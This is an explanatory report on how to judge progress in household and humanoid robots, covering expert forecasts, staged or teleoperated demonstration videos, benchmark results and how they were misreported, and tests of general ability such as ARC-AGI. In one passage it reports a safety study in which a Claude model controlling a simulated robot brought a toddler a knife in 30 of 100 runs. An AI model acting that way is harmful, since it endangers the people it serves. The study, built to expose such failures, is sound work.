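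Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, thinks learning in the physical world also has advantages. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, he points out that a badly folded T-shirt is obviously wrong and easy to fold again, whereas someone who gets a false answer from a chatbot may never notice. Mistakes in the kitchen also do much less harm than mistakes on the road, so a kitchen robot can safely make more of them than a self-driving car can. People can also correct a fairly competent robot in words. Levine's team improved one model by standing beside the robot and telling it what to pick up next.

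So far this is mostly a promise. In his summary of a 2026 conference talk, *Robotic Learning with Autonomous Data*, Levine says that most robot learning systems still rely mainly on demonstrations. If robots start to learn reliably from their own work, each robot sold will add more data, and the data gap could shrink much faster than it can through remote control.

### Forecasts for humanoid robots

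Experts disagree by a decade or more about how soon all this will change, partly because they are forecasting different things.

| Forecaster | Date | Event | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia | March 2025 | General-purpose humanoids | "a few-years-away problem", not a five-year one |
| Sergey Levine | September 2025 | Robots that run a household without help | Five years, as a median estimate |
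| Ken Goldberg | August 2025 | A breakthrough in humanoids like the one in chatbots | Not in two years, five years "or even 10 years" |
| Rodney Brooks | September 2025 | The first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity | "more than ten years away" |

Brooks's forecast is the most striking because it requires so little of the robot. Levine's robots would have to cook, clean and do the laundry for months at a time, while Brooks doubts that a humanoid with even the most basic hand skills will make money before late 2035. Brooks bases this on having rarely seen a new technique go from a laboratory demonstration to a working robot in less than ten years.

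The history of self-driving cars supports that caution. In 2015 Chris Urmson, who ran Google's project, hoped that his 11-year-old son would never need a driving licence. More than ten years later, Waymo operates in 11 cities, but nobody can buy a car that drives itself everywhere. Levine replies that the early projects began before computers could reliably recognise their surroundings or make sensible guesses about what would happen next. Robots now start with both abilities, although Levine accepts that handling objects is in some ways much harder than driving.

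All four forecasters have money or reputations at stake, so their reasons deserve more weight than the dates they predict. Nvidia sells chips to robot makers, and Levine's company needs investors who believe in general-purpose robots. Brooks's company makes wheeled warehouse robots that compete with humanoids for investment, and Goldberg's company sells the kind of engineered system he recommends.

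Evidence since September 2025 has strengthened the optimists' case on robots' skills. Robots have learned delicate tasks by sight, and a humanoid has sorted car parts on working production lines, but the companies haven't shown that such work pays for itself. Brooks didn't define "minimal dexterity", so it's debatable whether sorting metal brackets qualifies.

The word "humanoid" may cause even more argument. Brooks predicts that within 15 years companies will use it for machines with wheels, simple two-fingered grippers and one to three arms. If a robot of that kind is profitable in 2028, Huang could claim success, and Brooks could reply that the forecast was about a different kind of humanoid.

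## How do videos, shows and headlines distort the picture?

Anyone can check a claim about a chatbot by using it, but hardly anyone has access to a humanoid robot. Newman points out that even most people in AI have to rely on demonstration videos. A video can mislead even when all the footage is real, because viewers don't see who controlled the robot, how many attempts failed or how the crew arranged the room.

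### Who is controlling the robot

In October 2024, several of Tesla's Optimus humanoid robots served drinks at the launch of the Cybercab, the company's driverless taxi. "Optimus is not a canned video. It's not walled off," said Elon Musk, Tesla's CEO. The guests saw real robots up close, but according to Understanding AI, people were apparently steering them remotely because Tesla's software couldn't yet do the job.

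1X did much the same a year later. It launched NEO as "the world's first consumer-ready humanoid robot" while a person off to the side steered it, according to Dunya News' *Robots pour cocktails and run marathons, but still can't multitask* (2026). In the same article, Chris Matthieu of RealSense, which makes cameras for robots, says that "most of the humanoids you see are being teleoperated" or follow very specific paths. Matthieu is giving his impression, not a count, but as a supplier he has less reason than a robot maker to exaggerate what the robots can do.

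The event showed that Optimus's joints and hands were good enough to tend a bar. But the guests couldn't tell whether it could find a glass or choose a grip by itself, because the operator did both. This matters to buyers because a household robot that needs a full-time operator saves no labour.

### Cuts, speed and the best take

Newman links to one very impressive video that has "a suspiciously large number of camera cuts". A cut can hide a dropped object, a long pause or a person resetting the scene. Suppose a chore has ten steps and the robot succeeds at each step half the time. It would complete all ten about once in 1,000 attempts, since $0.5^{10} = 1/1{,}024$. A crew that films each step separately needs two takes per step on average, or 20 in all, and can then edit the ten successes together to look like a finished chore.

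An uncut video may still be the only success among many attempts. If a robot succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

A robot that succeeds one time in ten therefore has a 90% chance of producing at least one good take in 22 attempts.

The results in He, Ye and colleagues (2026), *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K*, show how much selection could matter. Their system, which came second in the 2026 round of the simulated household competition, completed 41.2% of tasks in the official test and an average of 40.9% over three rounds of their own testing. If they had counted a task as completed when any of the three rounds succeeded, and every attempt had the same independent 40.9% chance, the figure would have been 79%. The real figure would be lower, because a system tends to fail at the same hard tasks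 each time. BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) bans this kind of selection in entries and requires a single run of the final system, with one attempt at each version of a task, but no such rule applies to companies' promotional videos.

Sped-up footage hides how slow a robot is. Viewers can correct for this if the company states the speed and keeps it constant. In a video from Skild AI, a robot puts wireless earphones into their charging case, but the playback speed varies, so Rivière and Denain could say only that the robot seemed at least three times slower than a person. The video still has some value as evidence because the robot detects and corrects a misaligned earphone, though magnets in the case probably help.

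A falling object gives a rough check on a video's speed. Something dropped from 1 metre takes 0.45 seconds to land, or about 14 frames at 30 frames a second. If it lands in three or four frames, that part of the footage is running at about four times normal speed.

### Prepared scenes and rehearsed dances

In a demonstration from the University of California, Berkeley, a robot held planks in place for a simple IKEA shelf while a person drove all the screws. The final plank had handles made specially for the robot, which suggests that it couldn't grip an ordinary plank well enough. A viewer who noticed only that the shelf was built might assume that the robot could use a screwdriver and assemble other furniture.

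Preparation matters because small changes have often ruined demonstrations. Different lighting was sometimes enough, according to Understanding AI. This explains why roboticists at an Nvidia conference in March 2026 admired a two-armed robot from the start-up Generalist that put a phone into its box and took it out again, even though the task looked dull. Generalist said it had only a few days to prepare and hadn't trained the robot in the exhibition hall.

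Pete Florence, Generalist's chief executive, thinks the company has basically solved the problem of robots working in new surroundings, but not with new objects. Florence's example is a robot that has learned to put a lunchbox into a backpack with a zip and then has to use one with buckles.

Choreography removes even more uncertainty. In February 2026, humanoids from the Chinese company Unitree performed martial arts with human dancers at the Spring Festival Gala, China's televised New Year show. The robots spun, jumped and did backflips in sync. A year earlier, the robots in the show had walked stiffly and waved handkerchiefs.

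Nobody was steering the robots in 2026, so the performance is good evidence of progress in locomotion. But a dance is the same every night, and the choreographer plans each step in advance, so a robot could in principle perform it without recognising a single object. A robot doing laundry has to deal with a different heap of clothes each time, and the heap changes whenever the robot pulls something out.

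### From one feat to many

We can safely assume that a person who does a backflip can also climb stairs, carry a tray and pick up a can, because these skills depend on the same body and on years of everyday practice. A robot that does a backflip may have learned nothing else. Karol Hausman of Physical Intelligence told Understanding AI that people, himself included, "are not very good at judging progress in robotics", because they are impressed by acrobatics and don't realise how hard it is for a robot to pick up a Coke can.

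Brooks describes this mistake as confusing performance with competence. Performance is what a system did on one occasion, and competence is the wider ability that the same performance would indicate in a person. In a 2017 essay on mistaken predictions about AI, he gave the example of a program that labels a photograph as people playing Frisbee in a park. A person who could do that would also know a Frisbee's shape and roughly how far someone can throw one, but the program could not answer questions about either. Chatbots now can, so the example is dated, but the distinction still applies to robots.

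A robot's skill can be useful but narrower than it looks. In May 2026, a reporter for Understanding AI watched a robot made by Galbot work in a Chinese pharmaceutical warehouse, where it took boxes from a shelf and put them into a chute for delivery workers. Galbot had to train it on every new product, even if the box was similar in size to those it already handled, although the company said this took only five minutes.

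A human shape probably makes the mistake more tempting. Nobody expects a disc-shaped robot vacuum to load a dishwasher, but a machine with a head, two arms and two hands looks as if it should be able to. *Perceived Robot Capability* (2015), by Elizabeth Cha, Anca Dragan and Siddhartha Srinivasa, describes two studies, one on a robot's speed and one on its speech. People could overlook a real improvement, and could also credit a robot with improvements it didn't have. This is some evidence that people misjudge robots' abilities, but the studies were not about human shape, so they don't show how much a head and hands add.

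### How the 12% figure changed

Written reports can also mislead when they repeat a number without saying how researchers obtained it. The 12.4% success rate on simulated household tasks, from BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard* for 2025, was the top team's score in a hidden test. Most of the 18 teams did far worse. On the public version, the median team completed about 1% of tasks, and five completed none.

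*One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) describes the simulated robot as having a jointed torso and two arms with simple grippers. It moves on a base that can go in any direction, rather than walking on legs. Larchenko was on the team that won in 2025.

In April 2026 Stanford HAI's AI Index reported the result correctly in its body text, but the chapter highlights gave it as 12% of "real household tasks". The next sentence in the highlights described RLBench as a test in "software-based simulations", which made it sound as though the household test had taken place in homes. On 13 April Lynch repeated "real household tasks" on Stanford HAI's website and added two examples, "folding clothing or washing dishes".

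A day later, Ticong reported an 88% failure rate for humanoids, alongside a stock photograph of a silver humanoid standing in a kitchen with a young girl behind it. Ticong mentioned that RLBench was a simulation, but not that the household test was one too.

By October, the Chinese trade website RFID世界网 had put the 12.4% figure under Musk's name in the headline *马斯克：机器人成功率仅12.4%* (2026) ("Musk: robots' success rate is only 12.4%"). The text attributes the number to Stanford's report, not to Musk, who had complained at an event six days earlier that most robot demonstrations follow a preset routine. It also says that humanoids succeed 89.4% of the time in the laboratory and 12.4% in real homes. The 89.4% is the RLBench score, which was measured on a single simulated arm, so the article also wrongly presents that result as a humanoid's.

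Some of these errors make robots look better than they are. Real homes are usually harder than simulated ones, so the winning system of 2025 might well have completed fewer than 12% of the same tasks in a real house. But Figure's humanoid succeeded in 56% of its trials in real homes in September 2026, on three chores it had trained for. Neither percentage is a success rate for robots in general, because each depends on the tasks, the robot and the scoring rule.

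The 12.4% figure was also soon out of date. Entries for the 2026 competition closed on 16 October, the day RFID世界网 published its article. The winning team completed 48.2% of tasks, nearly four times the previous year's best.

The 2026 competition had 100 tasks instead of 50, and cut the time limit from twice the average human time to 1.5 times. Easier tasks explain little of the gain. With credit for partly finished tasks, the main model that Larchenko and colleagues trained scored 0.371 on the 50 old tasks and 0.392 on all 100. That implies about 0.41 on the 50 new tasks, so they were only slightly easier for this model. The best system has cut the failure rate from 88% to about 52%, so the 88% figure is out of date as of December 2026.

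### What the public believes

Despite such headlines, the public may have a fairly good idea of what AI in general can do. Anthropic surveyed its staff and American adults in August 2026 and published the results in October as *The AI expectations gap*. The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do but disagreed sharply about its future. Of the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults.

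Agreement between two groups doesn't prove either is right, although Anthropic's staff presumably know their own field well. It is also weak evidence about robots. People can form an opinion of a chatbot by using one for a few minutes, but most know humanoids only from videos and headlines.

Reader polls are much weaker evidence, even when the questions are directly about robots. Live Science's *'I doubt my wife would approve of the job the robot did'* reports a poll on whether readers would let a humanoid do their housework. Of the more than 600 people who had voted by 15 September 2026, 42% chose "take my chores, please" and 36% didn't trust a robot with their dishes or data.

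The voters were readers who chose to answer, so the percentages don't represent the public, and more votes wouldn't fix that. The question was also about what people want, and someone can want a robot to do the laundry while knowing that no robot on sale can do it reliably. Live Science introduced the results with the words "just because robots can do the work", which implies an ability that robots mostly lack, though the article later describes the technology as primitive.

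### Judging all AI by clumsy robots

Some people make the opposite mistake of concluding that AI as a whole is overrated when they see a humanoid fall over or drop a cup. The software that keeps a robot upright is usually quite different from the software that proves theorems, and developers train the two on different data, so a robot's fall isn't evidence of how well AI can do mathematics.

The same model can perform very differently when it controls a body. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations. Given text descriptions of the situations, the models nearly always responded helpfully, honestly and harmlessly. When they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations, they often misunderstood their surroundings. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations.

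Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the tests to expose failures, so the rates may not hold in ordinary use. Still, the models handle written questions better than someone who saw only the simulations would expect, and their written answers alone would lead a reader to overestimate how safely they could control a robot.

A clumsy robot may not show the best that AI can do with that body. In the 2026 competition, Larchenko and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, for 14 of the 100 tasks. It controlled the simulated robot through software tools. With credit for partly finished tasks, it averaged 0.639, while the team's own model, trained specifically to control the robot, averaged 0.108 on the same tasks. The team had picked these 14 because GPT-6 Astra did better on them in trials, so the gap exaggerates its overall advantage.

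GPT-6 Astra also had far more time to think than it would in a real kitchen, because the rules allowed up to 600 seconds for each reply and the simulated world pauses until the next command. He and colleagues describe another group's system, also based on GPT-6 Astra, that completed 37% of the 100 tasks with one attempt at each. It took more than 400 minutes per task on average, including preparation.

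A long history of failed forecasts also makes robots easy to dismiss. In 1983, one financial analyst predicted that personal robots would need another decade to find a real market, and in 2005 a South Korean minister predicted a robot in every Korean household by 2020. Bhamidipaty and colleagues, who collected these and many other predictions, compare them to the story of the boy who cried wolf, in which the wolf does eventually come. People who have stopped paying attention can easily miss the jump from 12.4% to 48.2% in a year.

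### Questions to ask of a video

Figure's video of a humanoid sorting packages is good to practise on because it runs for an hour without a cut, while most companies release short, heavily edited clips. The robot moves packages from one conveyor belt to another and turns them so a scanner can read the barcodes. It handles cardboard boxes quickly and roughly, but moves plastic packages more gently and spreads them out. The answers below draw on Rivière and Denain's assessment.

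| Question | Figure's package video |
|---|---|
| Who controls the robot? | Software, by Figure's account, though no video can rule out an operator off camera |
| Did the company cut the footage? | No, it shows a continuous hour |
| How fast is the robot? | About four times slower than an average worker |
| How often does it fail? | Figure claims 95% accuracy, but may have chosen a good hour |
| What happens after a mistake? | The robot sometimes struggles but recovers without a long stoppage |
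| How much does the scene vary? | Very little: one workstation and a few kinds of package |
| What is new to the robot? | Nothing that Figure identifies; it shows no transfer to other types or sizes of package |

Even at 95% accuracy, the robot would get about 30 packages wrong if it handled 600 in the hour, and somebody would have to find and correct them. At a quarter of a worker's pace, it would also have to run for 20 hours a day to sort as many packages as a person sorts in five hours.

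## When does progress on parts count as progress on general ability?

A better score on one ability may mean that machines are becoming more capable in general, or only that developers have become better at building that one ability. Only the first would be a reason to expect machines to catch up in other areas, such as housework.

### The first-step fallacy

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought AI researchers kept assuming, without evidence, that their work moves along a single line towards full AI, so that any improvement, however small, counts as progress. He called this the "first-step fallacy", a term from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes both brothers and lists this first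 among four fallacies behind overconfident predictions. Admirers have described IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, its question-answering system Watson and OpenAI's language model GPT-3 as steps towards full AI.

Whether progress on one part counts as progress on general ability depends on whether the method behind it can also achieve the rest. A monkey that climbs a tree gets a few metres closer to the moon, but climbing can't take it much further. A rocket that reaches 100 kilometres and falls back is still far from the moon, but it counts as progress because engineers can build larger rockets on the same principles.

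Mitchell gives reasons to doubt that a high benchmark score shows the ability the test is meant to measure. Neural networks are prone to shortcut learning, which means getting the right answers for the wrong reasons. For example, a network might recognise cows partly by the grass behind them, and then miss a cow on a beach. Benchmark names add to the confusion. When programs beat people on a test with "reading comprehension" in its name, headlines announced that computers were getting better than humans at reading, although the test covered only a narrow kind of reading.

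Some of the examples are now out of date. Mitchell named self-driving cars, housekeeping robots and conversational companions as technologies that had proved much harder than expected. Driverless taxis now carry passengers and chatbots hold long conversations, so only housekeeping robots still fit that description. Dreyfus expected common sense to be the main obstacle, and language models now have a good deal of it. GPT-3 looks much more like a real step toward general ability than Deep Blue, because its successors use the same basic method, while Deep Blue led to little outside board games. But nobody could have known this from GPT-3's scores alone. The fallacy is a mistake in reasoning, so people can make it even when the progress turns out to be real.

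### Having a skill and learning new ones

Chollet (2019) explains in *On the Measure of Intelligence* why a score on one task is weak evidence of general ability. Developers can make a program skilled at a task by building in their own knowledge of it or by training the program on enormous amounts of data. Neither method necessarily makes the program better at other tasks.

An extreme case is a program that stores video game situations, each paired with a good move, and acts by looking up the nearest match. With enough stored situations, it could play almost any video game well, but it would be useless at a game whose situations nobody had stored.

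OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, had a milder form of the problem. It beat top human players after training on 45,000 years of play, but when OpenAI let the public play against it, people who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat it within days. It could also play with only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out several weights, the measure is an average over many tasks of

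$$\frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{prior knowledge} + \text{experience}},$$

where generalisation difficulty is how far the task departs from what the system has already met. Suppose two robots both fold towels correctly 95% of the time, but one needed 1,000 demonstrations and the other needed 10. If they started with the same knowledge, they have equal skill, but the second is far more intelligent by this measure.

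Chollet argues that skill at chess is a good sign of intelligence only in people, who have to learn the game with an ability that also works for other things. A chess program may contain only the results of its engineers' intelligence. His argument is in line with Brooks's distinction between performance and competence. It is a reply to defenders of AI, who sometimes complain that critics change the standard for intelligence after a computer meets it, as happened with chess.

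Chollet also distinguishes degrees of generalisation. Local generalisation means handling new examples similar to those already seen, as when a program sorts new photographs of cats and dogs. Broad generalisation covers a whole area of activity, including situations the developers didn't foresee. Chollet's example is Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's test, in which a robot enters a random kitchen and makes a cup of coffee. Extreme generalisation extends to entirely new kinds of task, and in 2019 only people and perhaps some animals had it. Helix 2.5's test in 30 homes falls somewhere between local and broad, because it involved familiar chores with new objects in new homes.

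A speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that defining intelligence as efficient learning captures everything people mean by the word, but accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence. A retired surgeon who learns slowly may still know a great deal that a hospital would value.

How to count pretraining is also debatable. If the trillions of words a language model reads count as experience, the model learns very inefficiently. But a laundry that hires an adult doesn't count the 20 years that person spent learning to see and use their hands. An employer choosing between a model and a person needs to compare how much extra training each would need for the job, while someone studying how minds learn also needs to consider the earlier years.

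### How many parts can improve together

Language models are the best evidence against treating each ability as a separate problem. Researchers used to build separate programs for translation, answering questions and writing code, but pretraining on text improved all three together. When abilities share a cause, progress on one is evidence of progress on the others.

Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* explains that results on different AI benchmarks are highly correlated, which is why the group can combine them into a single index of capability. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that some AI systems are already generally intelligent "by reasonable standards", according to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. Even if they are right, general human-like ability also includes physical tasks, so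 demonstrating it would require further evidence.

Shared progress seems to extend to robots as well. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested how well general-purpose language models could control several robot bodies, mostly simulated. The combined score rose from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for the newer Claude Mythos Preview, although these are chat models, not models made for robots. Later in 2026, GPT-6 Astra did better than a purpose-trained model on 14 simulated household tasks that its users had picked for it.

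But a common cause improves only the abilities it affects. Text contains a lot about what a pan is for but very little about how hard to grip it. When the models had to direct a robot arm themselves, the best completed 5.5% of tasks, and no model got a fallen humanoid robot to stand up.

Benchmark scores can also rise together because developers all train for the same popular tests, even if untested abilities stay the same. Such training may explain why Qwen3.8-27B improved so much more on children's visual puzzles than on other visual tests. Correlated scores are better evidence of general ability when some of the tests are new and the developers didn't know about them in advance.

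Robotics now also has a common cause of progress in broad pretraining, which accounts for most of Helix 2.5's success in unfamiliar homes. A shared design is much weaker evidence of general progress. Figure's *Helix Learns to Fold Laundry* reports that the company moved an earlier Helix model from sorting packages to folding towels without changing the network's architecture. The design evidently suits both jobs, but this doesn't show that practice sorting packages made the robot better at folding towels.

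### Signs of a general ability

Suppose two household robots have the same scores for folding, carrying and wiping. One learned each skill separately, from its own set of demonstrations. The other learned more broadly and can adapt what it knows. The scores don't show this difference, but the second robot should do better when the work differs from what they practised.

| Sign | Separately trained skills | A general ability |
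|---|---|---|
| Transfer to new tasks | Success collapses on a task nobody prepared for | Success falls, but much of it remains |
| Joining of parts | Engineers have to connect the skills for each new job | One system combines skills it learned apart |
| Reliability over long chains | Small errors add up until the task fails | Success stays high as tasks get longer |
| Speed of learning | The tenth task needs as many demonstrations as the first | Each new task tends to need fewer |
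| Recovery from mistakes | The robot stops or repeats the failed movement | The robot notices and tries another way |

Developers can train for any one of these signs. If they train a robot on thousands of recorded recoveries from dropped towels, for example, it will recover well when it drops a towel. The tests are therefore most informative when the tasks are new to both the developers and the system, as Chollet also requires.

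Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) calls generalisation, or transfer, a bigger challenge in robotics than feats of agility or dexterity. The company trained the π0.5 model on data from about 104 homes and tested it in new ones. According to Rivière and Denain, it came close to the performance of a model trained directly in the test homes. The gap between the two models measures how much unfamiliar surroundings reduce performance. The result is good evidence of transfer to new homes, though not to new kinds of chore.

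Evidence on how quickly models learn is mixed. Berman and colleagues showed models a map of an L-shaped corridor and had them plan a four-legged robot's whole route in advance, with no camera to correct mistakes. Mythos Preview did well after one practice run, while the Opus models needed several. But the models had learned one sequence of commands rather than how to plan routes in general. On a harder course, neither Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 completed a trial, even with 20 practice runs.

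On simpler tasks, such as balancing a pendulum, newer Claude models mostly did no better than older ones at the first attempt but improved much more on later attempts. This improvement is promising, although it depended mainly on the last few steps the models had seen. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) introduced EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether AI improves with experience, and reported that AI struggles to do so.

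### The kitchen that no robot could clean

Cleaning a kitchen shows how hard it can be to combine parts that already work. In February 2026 Rivière and Denain divided the job into three parts: loading and starting the dishwasher, cleaning and putting away other items, and removing visible debris from the surfaces. Loading the dishwasher and cleaning the countertops were each close to the "validated in the lab" rating. No robot could do all three parts, so the whole job got the lower rating of "significant limits".

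Different companies' robots had done different parts of the task. Figure's humanoid loaded glasses, bowls and plates into a dishwasher, added detergent and started it, but didn't handle forks or knives, and Figure hadn't shown it working in an unfamiliar kitchen. Physical Intelligence's robot arms washed a greasy pan, wiped surfaces and put things in drawers, some of this in homes where they hadn't been trained. Sunday Robotics had shown a robot handling cutlery. Nobody can simply combine these abilities, because each model controls a different body with different hands and cameras.

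A robot that had all the skills would still have to combine them. It would have to clear the plates before wiping the counter and, if the dishwasher were full, decide which items to wash by hand. A wet gripper might also make it drop the next glass. Rivière and Denain note that nobody had tested variations such as a nearly full dishwasher or different amounts of food residue.

Ten kitchens, ten sets of dishes and ten states of the dishwasher make 1,000 combinations. Tests that vary one thing at a time cover at most 30 of them. A company can't train for every combination separately, so the robot has to handle most of them by combining what it has already learned.

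Robotics developers have had some success combining walking with handling objects. This is hard because lifting an object shifts the robot's balance and each step changes what it can reach. Older robots had separate controllers for the two, so they walked, stopped, steadied themselves and then reached out. Figure trained Helix 02 to control the whole body at once, and the robot can walk while holding dishes. But Figure still used a separate version of Helix 2.5 for each chore, and a household robot would need to switch between chores without anyone changing its software.

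### Sixty-one actions in a row

Helix 02's demonstration with the dishwasher consisted of 61 actions in four minutes, or one about every four seconds. If each action succeeds with probability $p$, the failures are independent, and any failure ruins the task, the chance of finishing is $p^{61}$. With 99% success per action, this is

$$0.99^{61} \approx 0.54.$$

A robot that almost never fails at any one action would still fail at the whole task nearly half the time. To finish 90% of the time, it would need

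$$p = 0.9^{1/61} \approx 0.9983,$$

or 99.83% per action, which is about one failure in 580.

Recovery changes this a great deal. Suppose that after a failed action the robot has a chance $r$ of noticing the problem while it can still fix it, and then gets one more try with the same chance of success. The probability of completing an action becomes

$$q = p + (1-p)\,r\,p.$$

The table shows the chance of finishing all 61 actions, with $r$ equal to 0.9 in the last column.

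| Success per attempt | Without recovery | With a second try after 90% of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4% | 64% |
| 99% | 54% | 94% |
| 99.83% | 90% | 99% |

A robot that succeeds at 95% of its attempts and usually notices its mistakes will finish more often than one that succeeds at 99% and never notices them. The first robot would need fewer than three extra attempts in a typical full run, which would add about 11 seconds. A robot that succeeds at 99% of its attempts could finish 90% of its runs if it got a second try after about 84% of its failures. For many chores, enabling those second tries may be easier than making every movement almost perfect.

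A second try doesn't help with a broken glass, or with a mistake the robot never notices, such as forgetting the detergent. It also helps less when the same problem affects both attempts. If the robot has misjudged where a glass is, repeating the same movement will miss again. Helix 2.5's recovery in one video is encouraging partly because the robot changed its angle before trying again. The earlier Helix model could also put back extra towels after picking up several at once.

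Failures in a real kitchen aren't independent either. Suppose the robot succeeds at every action in half of all kitchens and at 98% of actions in the other half. Its average is still 99%, but it would always finish in the easy kitchens and only 29% of the time in the hard ones, or about 65% of the time overall. A buyer with a hard kitchen would learn little from the average.

Figure says the dishwasher run included "implicit error recovery" but doesn't say how often the robot needed it. If the run had been Figure's only attempt, the success rate per action, counting recovered errors as successes, would probably be above 95%, but a robot with a rate in that range could still fail to finish most runs.

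### What an average can hide

Overall scores raise a similar problem, because a high average can conceal a part that barely works. Suppose a robot scores 0.95 for understanding instructions, 0.90 for recognising objects, 0.90 for moving around and 0.12 for handling things. The arithmetic mean is

$$\frac{0.95 + 0.90 + 0.90 + 0.12}{4} \approx 0.72,$$

which sounds fairly capable. The geometric mean multiplies the scores and takes the fourth root:

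$$(0.95 \times 0.90 \times 0.90 \times 0.12)^{1/4} \approx 0.55.$$

The arithmetic mean is right when a failure in one task doesn't spoil the others. If an office sends a system equal numbers of four kinds of request and the scores are its success rates, the system will complete 72% of the requests, and people can do the rest.

The geometric mean is better when every job needs every part. If the four scores are independent success rates and fetching a cup uses each ability once, the robot's chance of success is their product, about 9%. A robot that scored the geometric mean, 0.55, on every part would have the same chance, so 0.55 describes a typical part. But it is too optimistic as an estimate for the whole job, so a buyer would do better to look at the 9%.

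The same improvement can also affect the two means differently. Doubling the handling score to 0.24 raises the arithmetic mean by only 0.03, to 0.75, but it doubles the chance of fetching the cup. Raising object recognition from 0.90 to 1 would increase the arithmetic mean by almost as much, but it would improve the chance of fetching the cup by just a ninth.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) applies this to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a common name for AI with human-like breadth. Hendrycks and colleagues had scored GPT-5 in ten areas of mental ability and reported an arithmetic mean of 58%. The geometric mean is 16%, mainly because GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories. GPT-5 dates from 2025, so neither figure applies to the models of December 2026.

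The 16% depends heavily on the number substituted for zero. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaced zero with one millionth. Using one hundredth instead would have given about 40%. Geometric means are therefore unreliable when a score is close to zero, because ordinary tests can't measure the difference between one millionth and one hundredth.

Both means belong to a family,

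$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p},$$

where $s_i$ are the $n$ scores and $p$, which here is not a probability, sets how far strengths may make up for weaknesses. Setting $p = 1$ gives the arithmetic mean, and $p$ approaching 0 gives the geometric mean. At $p = -1$ the robot's four scores average 0.34, and as $p$ falls further the result approaches the weakest score, 0.12. Fourati averages the results from $p = -1$ to $p = 1$, which gives GPT-5 24% and GPT-4 7%. This avoids relying on one value of $p$, but somebody still has to choose the range.

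No kind of average can account for an ability that isn't on the list. The ten areas used to score GPT-5 include mathematics, memory and hearing, but not moving around or handling objects, so a system could score 100% without being able to pick up a cup.

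## What do tests of general ability show?

Several groups have tried to measure general ability directly. Their tests include puzzles that nobody has seen before, profiles of human mental abilities, and tasks that take people hours to finish. Hardly any of the tests involve a body. The best models of late 2026 score almost perfectly on the puzzles but fall short on open-ended work.

### Puzzles with unstated rules

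Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficient learning, devised the ARC-AGI tests to measure it. Each puzzle has a few pairs of grids of up to 30 by 30 cells, and each cell is one of ten colours. An unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), every puzzle is unique, so nobody can memorise the answers, and the puzzles require only elementary knowledge.

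Here is a small made-up puzzle in the same format, with 0 for an empty cell and other digits for colours. The two example pairs are

$$\begin{bmatrix}3&0&0\\0&2&0\\0&0&0\end{bmatrix}\rightarrow\begin{bmatrix}0&0&0\\0&0&0\\3&2&0\end{bmatrix}
\qquad
\begin{bmatrix}0&2&3\\0&5&0\\0&0&0\end{bmatrix}\rightarrow\begin{bmatrix}0&2&0\\0&5&0\\0&0&3\end{bmatrix}$$

The first pair suggests that coloured cells drop to the bottom row. In the second pair the 3 drops, but the 5 stays where it is and holds up the 2. So 5s are fixed, and everything else falls until something stops it. The solver then gets a new grid and has to produce the result:

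$$\begin{bmatrix}2&0&3\\3&0&0\\0&0&5\end{bmatrix}\rightarrow\begin{bmatrix}0&0&0\\2&0&3\\3&0&5\end{bmatrix}$$

On the left, the 3 falls to the bottom and the 2 lands on top of it. On the right, the 3 falls one cell and stops on the 5. Neither example showed one loose cell landing on another, so the solver has to extend the rule sensibly. Real puzzles are usually larger and combine more rules.

The puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 were designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. The set was also meant to exclude puzzles that a program could solve by testing enormous numbers of possible rules. The best models now solve nearly all of them. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 scored 98.5% on the first version of the test and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests.

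A system can do fairly well on these puzzles without being able to do much else. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that a network with only 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on a public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. Beam 1.0, a general model from October 2026, scored 23.5% on ARC Prize's own leaderboard. The two scores may come from different sets of puzzles, but a network that small almost certainly couldn't do most of what Beam can.

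### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, uses turn-based games instead of pairs of grids. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a player has to explore, build a model of how the game works, decide what to aim for, and plan how to get there.

One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. GPT-6 Astra played it in a special setup that let it write and run code. It first wrote a program to find routes through the maze, then added one for combat and another to predict the patrols. A fourth compared the predictions with what happened in the game.

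ARC Prize set the human baseline by having about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, play the games. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who finished it. Excluding players who gave up makes the baseline somewhat harder to match than a typical person's performance. ARC Prize originally used the second-best player on each level but decided that this gave luck too large a role, according to its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*.

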